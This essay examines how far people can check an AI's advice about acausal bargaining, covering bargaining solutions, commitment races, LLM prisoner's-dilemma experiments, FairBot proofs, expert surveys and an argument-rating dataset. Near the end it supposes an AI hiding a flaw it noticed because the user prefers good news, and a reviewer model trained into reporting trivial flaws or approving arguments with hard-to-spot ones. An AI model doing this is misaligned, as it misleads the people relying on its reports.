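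### Which bargain?

In the toy case, there was only one way to cooperate. Real agents could divide the gains in many ways, and each would have to guess which division the others have in mind. Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the participants' utility functions, but this leaves open what the weights should be. Treutlein shows that some natural ways of putting utilities on a common scale leave some agents worse off than no bargain would.

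He prefers the *Nash bargaining solution*, which picks the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains. He thinks agents might converge on it without communicating because it follows from a few plausible axioms. But the formula measures gains from a "disagreement point", which is what each agent would get if there were no bargain. When nobody bargains, it isn't clear what that would be.

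In one of Treutlein's examples, the choice of disagreement point determines whether one agent gains or loses from bargaining. Two agents get 4 each if both cooperate and 3 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that agent gets 2 and the other gets 5. The second agent also has a spiteful option, which gives the first agent −3 and itself 2 if the first doesn't cooperate. If the disagreement point is ordinary non-cooperation, the Nash solution gives both agents 4. If it is the spiteful outcome, the second agent gets 4.75 and the first gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get without a bargain. Treutlein thinks it reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion, and suspects that threats matter even less between agents who can't communicate, but he leaves the question open.

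A third agent adds another difficulty. In a different example, three agents each get 3 on their own, and the Nash solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The third agent gets the most, although it can do very little for the other two, who would get 5 each if they cooperated only with each other. An AI that recommends the three-way bargain is asking those two to give up 0.67 each for the third. Some people would call this generous and others unfair, and better observations wouldn't help them agree.

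The formula can also depend on a prior, the probabilities an agent starts with before it learns anything about its own situation. When agents are uncertain about who else exists, Treutlein uses a version of the Nash solution that gives more weight to types with a higher prior probability. He assumes all agents share one prior, which he admits is unrealistic, at least for humans.

Checking that a bargain is an equilibrium doesn't narrow the choice much. Treutlein uses *dependency equilibria*, in which every agent does as well as it can, given what it can infer from its own choice about everyone else's. He proves that any outcome that leaves every type better off than non-cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium, because each agent may believe that if it departed from the bargain, the others would stop cooperating too. An AI could truthfully report that its proposed bargain is an equilibrium,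 but so is the lopsided split of 2.5 and 4.75, and so would be a bargain that gave nearly all the gains to somebody else.

Little of this is settled. One of Treutlein's open questions is whether humans can make useful progress on the distribution of values and beliefs among distant cooperators, or whether only superintelligent AI could. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, includes work from as recently as 2025 in its *Overview* of research on the subject, but says there that the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

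### Who commits first?

An agent may get a better bargain by committing before the other side does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and get −10 each. A driver who visibly locks her steering wheel leaves the other with a choice between −1 and −10, so he swerves. But he can reason the same way, and if both lock their wheels, they crash.

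Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that consequentialist agents can get caught in races of this kind, in which each wants to commit as soon as possible. A consequentialist, as he uses the term, chooses entirely on the basis of expected consequences, so it doesn't care whether someone maliciously made its options bad. It will therefore swerve for a driver who locked her wheel to exploit it, which makes exploiting it worthwhile. Committing too early can be disastrous, and Kokotajlo warns that building advanced AI systems and letting them modify themselves may create such a situation.

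For agents who can't communicate, committing "first" can mean committing before thinking about the other agent, rather than earlier in time. If I predict you by reasoning about how you think, and I find that you have committed to demanding most of the gains, I may accept the rest. You then benefit from having committed without first thinking about me, and I might have done better by committing before I thought about you. Each of us therefore has an incentive to stop thinking early, when more thought might have prevented a clash.

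*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an agent can easily resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the solution might work, but now claims only that it would stop a small conflict between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. This narrower claim assumes that both sides have already raced and that their commitments are nearly compatible.

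This makes an AI's advice about commitments especially hard to check. Its users could inspect the commitment it proposes to make and see whether it had thought about the other side beforehand, but they couldn't inspect the other side's commitment. If the two commitments were incompatible, the harm might occur entirely where the users can't observe it, and they would go on believing that the advice had been sound.

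### Telling language models that they are alike

Researchers can run experiments on a closely related version of the problem. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models cooperate more when told that the other player reasons as they do. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and the cooperator got nothing. In the prompt, the researchers gave a similarity score between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten, and defined it as a measure of how similarly the two players reason when they face the same strategic problem. They also told each model that both players were trying to maximise their own points and that the other player could see the score. They sampled each decision ten times.

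When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt included a similarity score, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout.

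Many of the models' written explanations resemble the toy calculation. In some, the model treats a score of s as the probability that the other player will make the same choice, and assumes that the other player will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. When Kundu and colleagues increased the benefits of cooperating, which lowers this threshold, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly every time once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100%, as CDT recommends.

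The models were much less sensitive to where the score came from. In a further test with five of them, the prompt attributed the score to one of ten sources, including random coin tosses and die rolls. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from these random sources. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated such scores as meaningless, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Cooperation also depended on wording. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage *difference*, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

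The estimate of similarity also depended on who made it. Kundu and colleagues had the models answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, and used how often their answers agreed as the similarity score. With that score, the models defected almost every time and averaged 1.02 points. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the average rose to 1.62. In the toy case, this would be like replacing a low estimate of d with a high one because the agents examined each other and judged themselves similar.

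These results are useful to anyone who deploys several AI systems that will interact with one another, but they have limited bearing on acausal bargaining because the experimenters have direct access to the players. The experimenters supply the score, fix the payoffs, make sure that both sides know the rules, and record both moves. An AI proposing a bargain with distant agents would have to estimate all of this itself, and for far more than two agents. In a three-player version of the game, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, even at a score of 100%. The results are also too imprecise for the toy case, where a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can change the advice. With ten samples, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for a model that cooperates half the time.

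The experiment also measures what the models do, but the dispute is about what they should do. Kundu and colleagues say that they are unlikely to settle whether an ideally rational agent would respond to similarity, since such a response already requires some EDT-style reasoning. Pairs that cooperated earned more points than pairs that defected, but defenders of CDT expect that, just as they expect one-boxers to end up richer in Newcomb's problem.

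## Which parts of an AI's recommendation can a human check?

People who can't observe how an acausal bargain turns out can still check much of the argument for entering it. As an invented example, suppose a charitable foundation asks an AI whether to spend some of its budget on things that distant civilisations would value. The AI replies:

> I recommend adopting evidential decision theory (EDT) and cooperating with similar distant agents. Under EDT, you should cooperate with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma, and you are in much the same position towards about a million agents elsewhere in the universe. You will lose 1 unit of value by cooperating. Each agent can give you 0.001 units by cooperating, and your cooperation makes each one 1 percentage point more likely to do so, so you can expect a net gain of 9 units. Logicians have also proved that agents who understand each other's reasoning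 will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. I have looked for serious flaws in this argument and found none.

This short answer contains at least seven claims, and the foundation would have to check each of them differently.

| Claim | Available check | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| EDT recommends cooperating with a twin | Apply EDT's definition to the payoffs | The AI has described EDT correctly in this case |
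| The expected gain is 9 units | Redo the sum | The figure follows from the AI's inputs and formula |
| A theorem shows that such agents cooperate | Find the exact statement and check the proof, by hand or by computer | The conclusion follows from the theorem's definitions and assumptions |
| The theorem and the calculation fit the foundation's situation | Compare each assumption with the situation | No assumption on the list is plainly false |
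| There are a million such agents, each 1 point more likely to cooperate | Research on the number of agents; no direct measurement of the correlation | The inputs are compatible with what people can observe |
| A rational agent follows EDT | Arguments on both sides, but no agreed test | EDT has survived the objections considered so far |
| The argument has no serious flaw | Look for one | This search didn't find one |

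### The theory and the arithmetic

Checking what EDT recommends takes one line of algebra. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, defecting adds $1,000 to an agent's payoff, and her twin's cooperation adds $1,000,000. If d is again the amount by which her cooperating raises the probability that her twin cooperates, EDT recommends cooperating when $1,000,000d is more than $1,000, that is, when d is above 0.001. With an exact twin, d is close to 1, far above that threshold, so the AI's claim passes the check.

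The AI's arithmetic is also correct, since 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 is 10, and subtracting the cost of 1 leaves 9. But redoing the calculation only checks the terms that the AI included. It wouldn't reveal that the AI left out the sacrifices of other agents who share the foundation's values, and including those could turn the gain into a loss.

Language models have become very good at identifying what decision theories recommend. The main evidence is DTBench, a multiple-choice test from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It covers Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice gives evidence about what predictors, copies or similar agents do. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes 407 of the questions as having objectively correct answers. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them, and a second expert, Emery Cooper, checked every answer. Random guessing scores 40%.

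Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in August 2026, in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of these 407 questions right, missing about eight. A model that reliably answered 97% of them correctly and chose at random on the rest would score about as well. To compute Fable 5's score on their overall index, which includes DTBench, they used answers from another model, Claude Opus 5, wherever Fable 5 refused a question, so some of the credited answers may not be Fable 5's own.

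A near-perfect score shows that a model knows the theories very well, but not that it can choose between them. Lewis and Yudkowsky, who defended different theories, could agree on the whole answer key. Two models could get all 407 questions right even if one recommended EDT and the other CDT.

DTBench can't score a model on which decision theory is correct, because experts don't agree on the answer. It has another 130 questions about which recommendations a model itself endorses, but these don't count towards the score. A low score would still be a good reason to ignore an AI's advice, because a model that misdescribes EDT is unlikely to have good reasons for adopting it.

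A high score also doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is right. The questions are precise enough for two experts to agree on the answer, but the foundation's question doesn't specify who the distant agents are or what they know. Cooper and colleagues also find that the best models score well below the estimated ceiling on the other two parts of their index, which test how well models judge arguments and how consistent their views are.

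### Two programs that can read each other

The AI's appeal to a theorem is harder to check. There is a real and surprising theorem behind it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play the game once, after each has received the other's source code.

Earlier researchers had found a simple program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two such programs cooperate, but a trivial difference in their code would make them defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

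Barasz and colleagues consider a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proof must use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is also powerful enough to describe programs. As long as the axioms don't prove anything false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

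It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so they might seem to be stuck. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate, using a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", then it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument is then:

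1. If there is a proof of X, each FairBot can prove that the other will cooperate.
2. Each FairBot therefore cooperates, which makes X true.
3. These two steps follow from how FairBot works, so the formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove X. Both FairBots therefore cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues show that the argument works even if the two FairBots are different programs written in different programming languages. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation for identical FairBots in a few lines that someone who knows some logic can follow by hand.

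Most of the difficulty is in Löb's theorem. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines why it holds in this setting, using the sentence "If there is a proof of this sentence, the agents will cooperate." Suppose there is a proof of it. The agents could check that proof and use both its existence and the sentence itself to prove that they will cooperate. They would then cooperate, because they are designed to do so when they find such a proof. So if there is a proof of the sentence, the agents will cooperate. This is what the sentence says, so we have proved it. Since there is now a proof of the sentence, the agents will cooperate.

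The argument about the agents is valid, but many people will suspect a trick, and a very similar argument does fail. *Löb's Theorem*, an anonymous draft from 2016, discusses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it says holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence says. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. This argument fails because a formal language of this kind can't express the truth of its own sentences. The argument about the agents relies instead on whether a sentence has a proof, which the language can express.

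### What a proof assistant certifies

A *proof assistant* is software that checks each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. It is useful for arguments like these because a valid one and an invalid one can look almost the same to a person.

Experts' intuitions about FairBot's behaviour are also poor. An unlimited search for proofs could go on forever, so Critch and colleagues study a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters. They call it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", and prove that two DUPOCs cooperate if k is large enough. They described the game to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who discussed it in small groups for about five minutes. Around 95% guessed that the programs would reach the search limit without finding a proof and defect. If an AI gave the right answer with a formal proof, a person could reasonably trust the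 proof over the experts' guesses.

But a proof assistant checks only whether a conclusion follows from the definitions. Critch and colleagues also define CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection". Two CUPODs defect against each other when k is large, and the proof is the same as for DUPOC, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". Yet CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC, because it cooperates by default and, if its proofs are sound, never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

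The foundation's AI said that agents who understand each other's reasoning will cooperate. CUPODs are a counterexample, because they can read each other's code and still defect. A proof assistant would have accepted the theorem about DUPOC but couldn't have caught this mistake, which lies in the AI's overly broad English summary of the theorem. To notice it, the foundation would have to compare the summary with the formal statement.

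The anonymous draft shows that it can be misleading to hear only that a proof assistant has accepted a proof. Its shortest treatment of Löb's theorem takes twelve lines in a proof assistant called Agda, but the miniature language in those lines has only one rule of proof, Löb's theorem itself. The draft explains that these lines prove that people can add Löb's theorem as a rule to certain formal languages without causing a contradiction. A later version, of about a hundred lines, derives the theorem from the assumption that the language contains *quines*, programs that output their own source code. Agda accepts both versions, and only someone who reads the assumptions would know that the second proves much more.

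Someone also has to decide how to define the programs. In the draft's main treatment of the prisoner's dilemma, a "bot" outputs a statement that is true if the bot cooperates and false if it defects, without searching for anything. The draft leaves the proof that this FairBot cooperates with itself as an exercise. Its appendix has a simple proof for an alternative version, which lacks a general definition of a bot. Both versions are reasonable, but checking proofs in Agda can't establish which one better describes a program that someone might actually run.

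### Is FairBot rational?

People who agree on how the programs behave may still disagree about which one behaves rationally. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, since FairBot could get a higher payoff by defecting. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. They prove that PrudentBot behaves this way, but they use an analogy to argue that it should.

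Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and make you ill enough to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but you know that it almost certainly won't. Formally, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating and you defect by staying at home. Nobody would go out and infect their friends to repay the virus. Barasz and colleagues conclude that we often have no qualms about defecting against something that cooperates unconditionally. People may disagree about whether a virus is a good stand-in for an agent who trusts everybody, but the theorem is true either way.

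Barasz and colleagues also looked for a satisfactory sense in which one of these programs is the best, and didn't find one. They study a broad class of programs that decide by looking for proofs about their opponents' behaviour. If two of these programs behave differently towards any opponent in the class, a third program in the class will cooperate with one and defect against the other. Therefore, no program can do at least as well as all the others against every opponent. They don't rule out a better definition of "best", but someone would have to propose and defend it.

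### Does the theorem apply to distant agents?

A theorem supports a recommendation only if its assumptions are close enough to the facts. The foundation can check this without taking a view about EDT. The theorems about FairBot and DUPOC assume that each program has a reliable copy of the other program's code and enough computing power to find the proof. The foundation has no copy of a distant agent's code and can't send its own reasoning to agents its messages can't reach. It also doesn't know whether the distant agents resemble DUPOC or CUPOD.

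Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". Their main reason is that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial.

The AI might answer that the theorem doesn't need perfect certainty. Critch and colleagues do have a version for programs that choose partly at random, but these programs still read each other's code. Each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. When q is at least 0.5 and the search is long enough, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, so a q of 0.9 guarantees mutual cooperation at least 80% of the time.

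Critch and colleagues also suggest that human institutions might cooperate in a similar way. Two organisations could inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. If each is disposed to cooperate once it knows the other will, the prediction could be self-fulfilling. The researchers conjecture that a simpler proof of Löb's theorem would support this reasoning. Even if this works for organisations on Earth, distant civilisations can't inspect one another.

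FairBot also isn't an EDT agent, because it doesn't calculate expected utilities or treat its own act as evidence of anything. So even if two FairBots could find each other across the universe, their cooperation would not show that anyone should adopt EDT. The foundation should therefore drop the theorem from the argument. Dropping it doesn't refute the recommendation, since the calculation of 9 units never used the theorem, but it does remove what looked like the most rigorous support.

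Judging whether the model fits is easy here, because one assumption is plainly false. In many cases every assumption is roughly true, and somebody has to judge whether the approximation is good enough. The calculation of 9 units, for example, treats a million agents as equally similar to the foundation and equally able to help it. Nobody thinks this is exactly right, and no formal check can show how much the difference matters.

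### Two valid proofs with opposite conclusions

An AI could try to prove that evidential decision theory (EDT) itself is correct. The proof would have to start from some principle about rational choice, and a proof assistant would not check that principle.

Newcomb's problem makes this easy to see. Take the following two principles:

- **Average returns:** choose the act whose performers can expect to end up with more money.
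- **Dominance:** if an act can't affect the state of the world, and pays more than the alternative in every state, choose it.

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers end up richer on average, so the average-returns principle implies one-boxing. The contents of the boxes are already fixed and taking both always adds $1,000, so dominance implies two-boxing. An AI could write out both arguments formally, and a proof assistant would accept both.

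If the AI put both principles into a single formal theory, along with the statement that an agent can't be required to do both things at once, the proof assistant would also accept a derivation of a contradiction. This would show that nobody can consistently hold both principles without restriction, which some people who hold both may not have realised. But it wouldn't show which principle to give up. Ahmed and Price would keep something like the first, and Lewis something like the second.

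The AI could try to derive one of these from a deeper principle, but a sceptic could then question that principle. The derivation can still be useful, because a person might find the deeper principle more obvious than the theory it supports. If an argument replaces "follow EDT" with three simple axioms, readers can disagree about something more specific. The proof assistant can then check that the axioms imply EDT, which means that anyone who rejects EDT must reject at least one of them.

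### Finding a flaw and finding none

The last claim in the AI's reply is that it looked for serious flaws and found none. This might be the most reassuring claim in the reply, and it is the one the foundation is least able to check.

Suppose the AI had instead reported that the calculation leaves out the sacrifices of 99 agents who share the foundation's values. The foundation could confirm that the formula has no such term, add one, and get a loss of 90 instead of a gain of 9. It could do this without trusting the AI, even if it would never have thought of the problem on its own. But when the AI reports that it found no flaw, the foundation has no specific claim to check. The argument may be sound, the AI may have missed a flaw, or it may have noticed one and not mentioned it because it expected the foundation to prefer good news.

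Failing to find a proof can mean very little. CUPOD, for example, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Suppose it plays against DefectBot, a program that always defects, and can only consider proofs of up to ten characters. DefectBot's code makes it obvious that it will defect, but a proof of this doesn't fit in ten characters, so CUPOD cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, it would find the proof and defect.

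The value of a clean report depends on how likely the reviewer was to catch a flaw if there was one. Suppose 50 out of every 100 recommendations like this one have a serious flaw, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. A reviewer who catches 80% of the flaws will pass the 50 sound recommendations and 10 flawed ones, so about 17% of those passed are flawed. With a reviewer who catches only 20%, 40 flawed ones pass and the figure rises to 44%, even though both reviewers' clean reports would read the same.

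The foundation could estimate the catch rate by planting errors in some arguments and counting how many the AI reports. This would work reasonably well for arithmetic errors and misdescribed theories. It would work less well for missing considerations, because the foundation can only remove considerations that someone has already thought of. An AI that finds every planted arithmetic error may still miss the most important omissions.

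A formal proof can be checked completely, because each step must follow one of a fixed list of rules and a proof assistant can verify every step. There is no comparable list of the ways a model can misdescribe the world or a principle of rationality can be wrong, so people looking for these errors can't tell when they have finished. Wei Dai has the same worry about searching an AI for decision-theoretic flaws.

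People can also check a reported flaw and still disagree about whether it is one. Omitting a cost from a sum is a mistake by anyone's standards, but an AI might instead object that EDT loses money on Arntzenius's baseball bets. The foundation could confirm the arithmetic in a minute, yet Ahmed and Price would still say that the average is taken over the wrong group of bets.

The same asymmetry makes it hard to train an AI to be a good reviewer. Cooper and colleagues note that current training depends heavily on reliable feedback, and that models are typically worse at tasks where nobody can verify the results empirically or mathematically. Developers could reward a model for each reported flaw that people confirm, but when it reports none, they would not know whether it was right or had missed something. If they rewarded only confirmed flaws, the model might learn to report many trivial ones.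 If they also rewarded it for reporting no flaws when nobody could find one, it might learn to approve arguments whose flaws people are unlikely to notice.

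## Can human experts supply the missing standard?

When nobody can check an AI's answer directly, a developer could ask specialists for the right answer and mark the AI against what most of them say. People rely on doctors and engineers in a similar way, but those experts have track records because others can see whether their patients recover and their bridges stand. Decision theorists have no track record on Newcomb's problem because nobody has been able to score their answers.

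### Counting votes

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that asked around 2,000 philosophers 100 questions, including whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Of the 1,071 people who answered that question, 39% chose two boxes, 31% chose one box and 31% gave other answers, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The figures total slightly more than 100% because respondents could choose several answers. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

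A forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks the answers down by specialism. The last three rows of the table cover a narrower set of departments, chosen to be comparable with those in a 2009 survey.

| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Decision theorists, narrower set | 22 | 23% | 73% |
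| Epistemologists, narrower set | 129 | 32% | 47% |
| Greek and Roman philosophy specialists, narrower set | 17 | 41% | 29% |

Decision theorists favour two-boxing by more than three to one, with about 35 of the 48 choosing two boxes and 10 choosing one. Suppose each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. Each vote in the 25-vote margin then multiplies the odds that two-boxing is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so someone who started undecided should favour two-boxing by about 25,000 to 1.

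That result is less decisive than it looks, because the same formula gives implausible odds when applied to all philosophers. Their margin of about 84 votes would give odds of more than 100 trillion to 1, though most people would call that vote a split. The formula goes wrong partly because it assumes that votes are independent, and philosophers read the same papers and teach one another. The 60% is also a guess, since estimating how often decision theorists are right about such questions would require knowing the answers. If the true figure were 40%, the same votes would favour one-boxing just as strongly.

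The forum post's author, a one-boxer, calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and ranks the other specialisms by how much better they did. The author is judging the experts on the assumption that one-boxing is correct. The author guesses, with low confidence, that some fields did better because their members have had less exposure to the culture of analytic philosophy and think more like the general public. A two-boxer could accept this explanation and say that the exposure taught specialists the right answer.

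A developer who used the majority verdict as a label would therefore train a model to two-box based on the answers of a few dozen people. If she instead took each label from a randomly chosen decision theorist, two such labels would match only about 58% of the time. The labels also wouldn't identify a theory, because EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing, and the several families of causal theory all recommend two-boxing in the standard case.

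She could train the model to report the split among decision theorists and check that it gives 73% rather than 50%. That question has a ground truth, but answering it correctly only shows that the model knows what decision theorists think, not which view is correct.

### The same case in different words

Expert votes are worth even less if they depend on how someone asks the question. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

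In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people each program would save, and others read the same outcomes described as deaths. When participants met a scenario of this kind for the first time, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble in the "die" version, compared with 32% in the "saved" version. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

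The order of the cases also affected participants' ratings. Participants rated the morality of diverting a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five, and of pushing someone into its path to save the five. Of those who saw the diversion first, 24% gave both acts the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw the pushing first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for philosophers who could resist these effects. They asked half of the participants to reflect on other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar cases but were no less affected. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, were no less affected either.

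A philosopher could defend the inconsistent answers by reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe program more attractive in that version. But a difference in meaning would not easily explain why participants who had already seen a scenario with the opposite wording gave answers closer to 50%.

None of these cases is Newcomb's problem, and someone who has published on it for twenty years may well give the same answer however it is worded. The evidence is also weaker for general principles than for particular cases. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases substantially influenced which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, but the later study did not reproduce this for the main principle it tested. Still, arguments about decision theory rely heavily on verdicts about particular cases, such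 as whether it is silly to refuse to pet the kitten. Anyone collecting such verdicts as labels should at least vary the order and wording of the cases and check whether the verdicts change.

### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues instead ask experts to rate arguments, and they collect the ratings in a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). They think that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how good an argument is, especially when they know what it is replying to. For example, supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can both see that its struggle with infinite amounts of value is a sensible objection to the theory, but nearly irrelevant as a reply to someone who has explicitly defended it only for finite cases.

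Each item in LMCA pairs a *position text*, which can be anything from one line to a long essay, with a *critique* that tries to refute it. The position texts come from books, blogs, magazines, philosophy coursework and language models. A human rater gives the critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
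| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique states is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The rater multiplies strength by centrality to get a starting point for the overall score. This product is meant to be the proportion by which the critique should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the position compelling. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either one would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X would lower Z's probability to 50%, a fall of one third, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique is half successful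 against X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17.

Raters give no credit for appeals to authority. If a critique's only objection to one-boxing were that most decision theorists two-box, it would get a strength of 0. Raters also give little credit for disagreement without an argument. When a position is ambiguous, they judge the critique mainly against the plausible reading on which the critique is weakest.

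One position text claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". That objection is mistaken because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique objects to the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her moral beliefs too. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

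Both critiques got full marks for centrality, because either would refute the argument if it were right. A person can tell the good critique from the bad one without having decided whether moral conclusions ever follow from facts. But Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9, on the grounds that a premise about a belief with an "ought" in it isn't purely descriptive.

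### How closely do the raters agree?

LMCA would be no better than a survey if raters disagreed about arguments as much as they do about conclusions. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement between two raters as a weighted average of the differences between their scores, with half the weight on the overall score. Emery Cooper rated nearly every item. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his scores differed from her first scores by 0.139 on average. The scores from OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, differed by 0.208. Two other raters, Alexander Kastner and Chi Nguyen, also came closer to Cooper's scores than GPT-5 did.

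In a more careful test, these four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a score only because of a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed. Their average distances from the group's final average score ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's distance was 0.169.

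These figures slightly favor the humans because each person's own final scores went into the average and GPT-5's didn't. Some convergence is also expected after a day of talking. A better sign is that the raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. Cooper and colleagues hoped for this result, but it is a single case.

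Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One concerned a critique of the position that being poor doesn't make a person less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs just after birth, but not if they were born without legs. The overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling each rater found this comparison.

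Many arguments about decision theory have this form. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that intuitions about an example often go together with views about the conclusion. They also mention a position that rests entirely on one-boxing and a critique that simply rejects one-boxing. A rater can't score that critique without taking a side on Newcomb's problem. They found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation did, but allow that other raters might have produced a different result. Decision theory had little influence on the agreement figures. According to the release note *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, only a small minority of the items at that stage were about decision theory or AI safety.

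### One rater, and her colleagues

The September 2025 paper covers 951 critiques. Cooper and colleagues report that by August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques, and Oesterheld had rated those 16, so a model that does well on LMCA has mostly learned to predict Cooper's ratings.

The rater has put a lot of effort into her ratings. She usually spends 5 to 15 minutes on a short item, and the interface hides who wrote the critique, although a reader can often tell when a language model did. In the 52-critique test, she reviewed most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and her average distance from the group's eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Much of the original distance was therefore error she could find by herself.

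Double-checking can't remove a bias that she doesn't notice. By default she sees the critiques of one position in sequence, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' judgements shift in this kind of arrangement. She has also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest AI judges. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it would miss those she shares with the models, so the corrections could make the models look better than they are.

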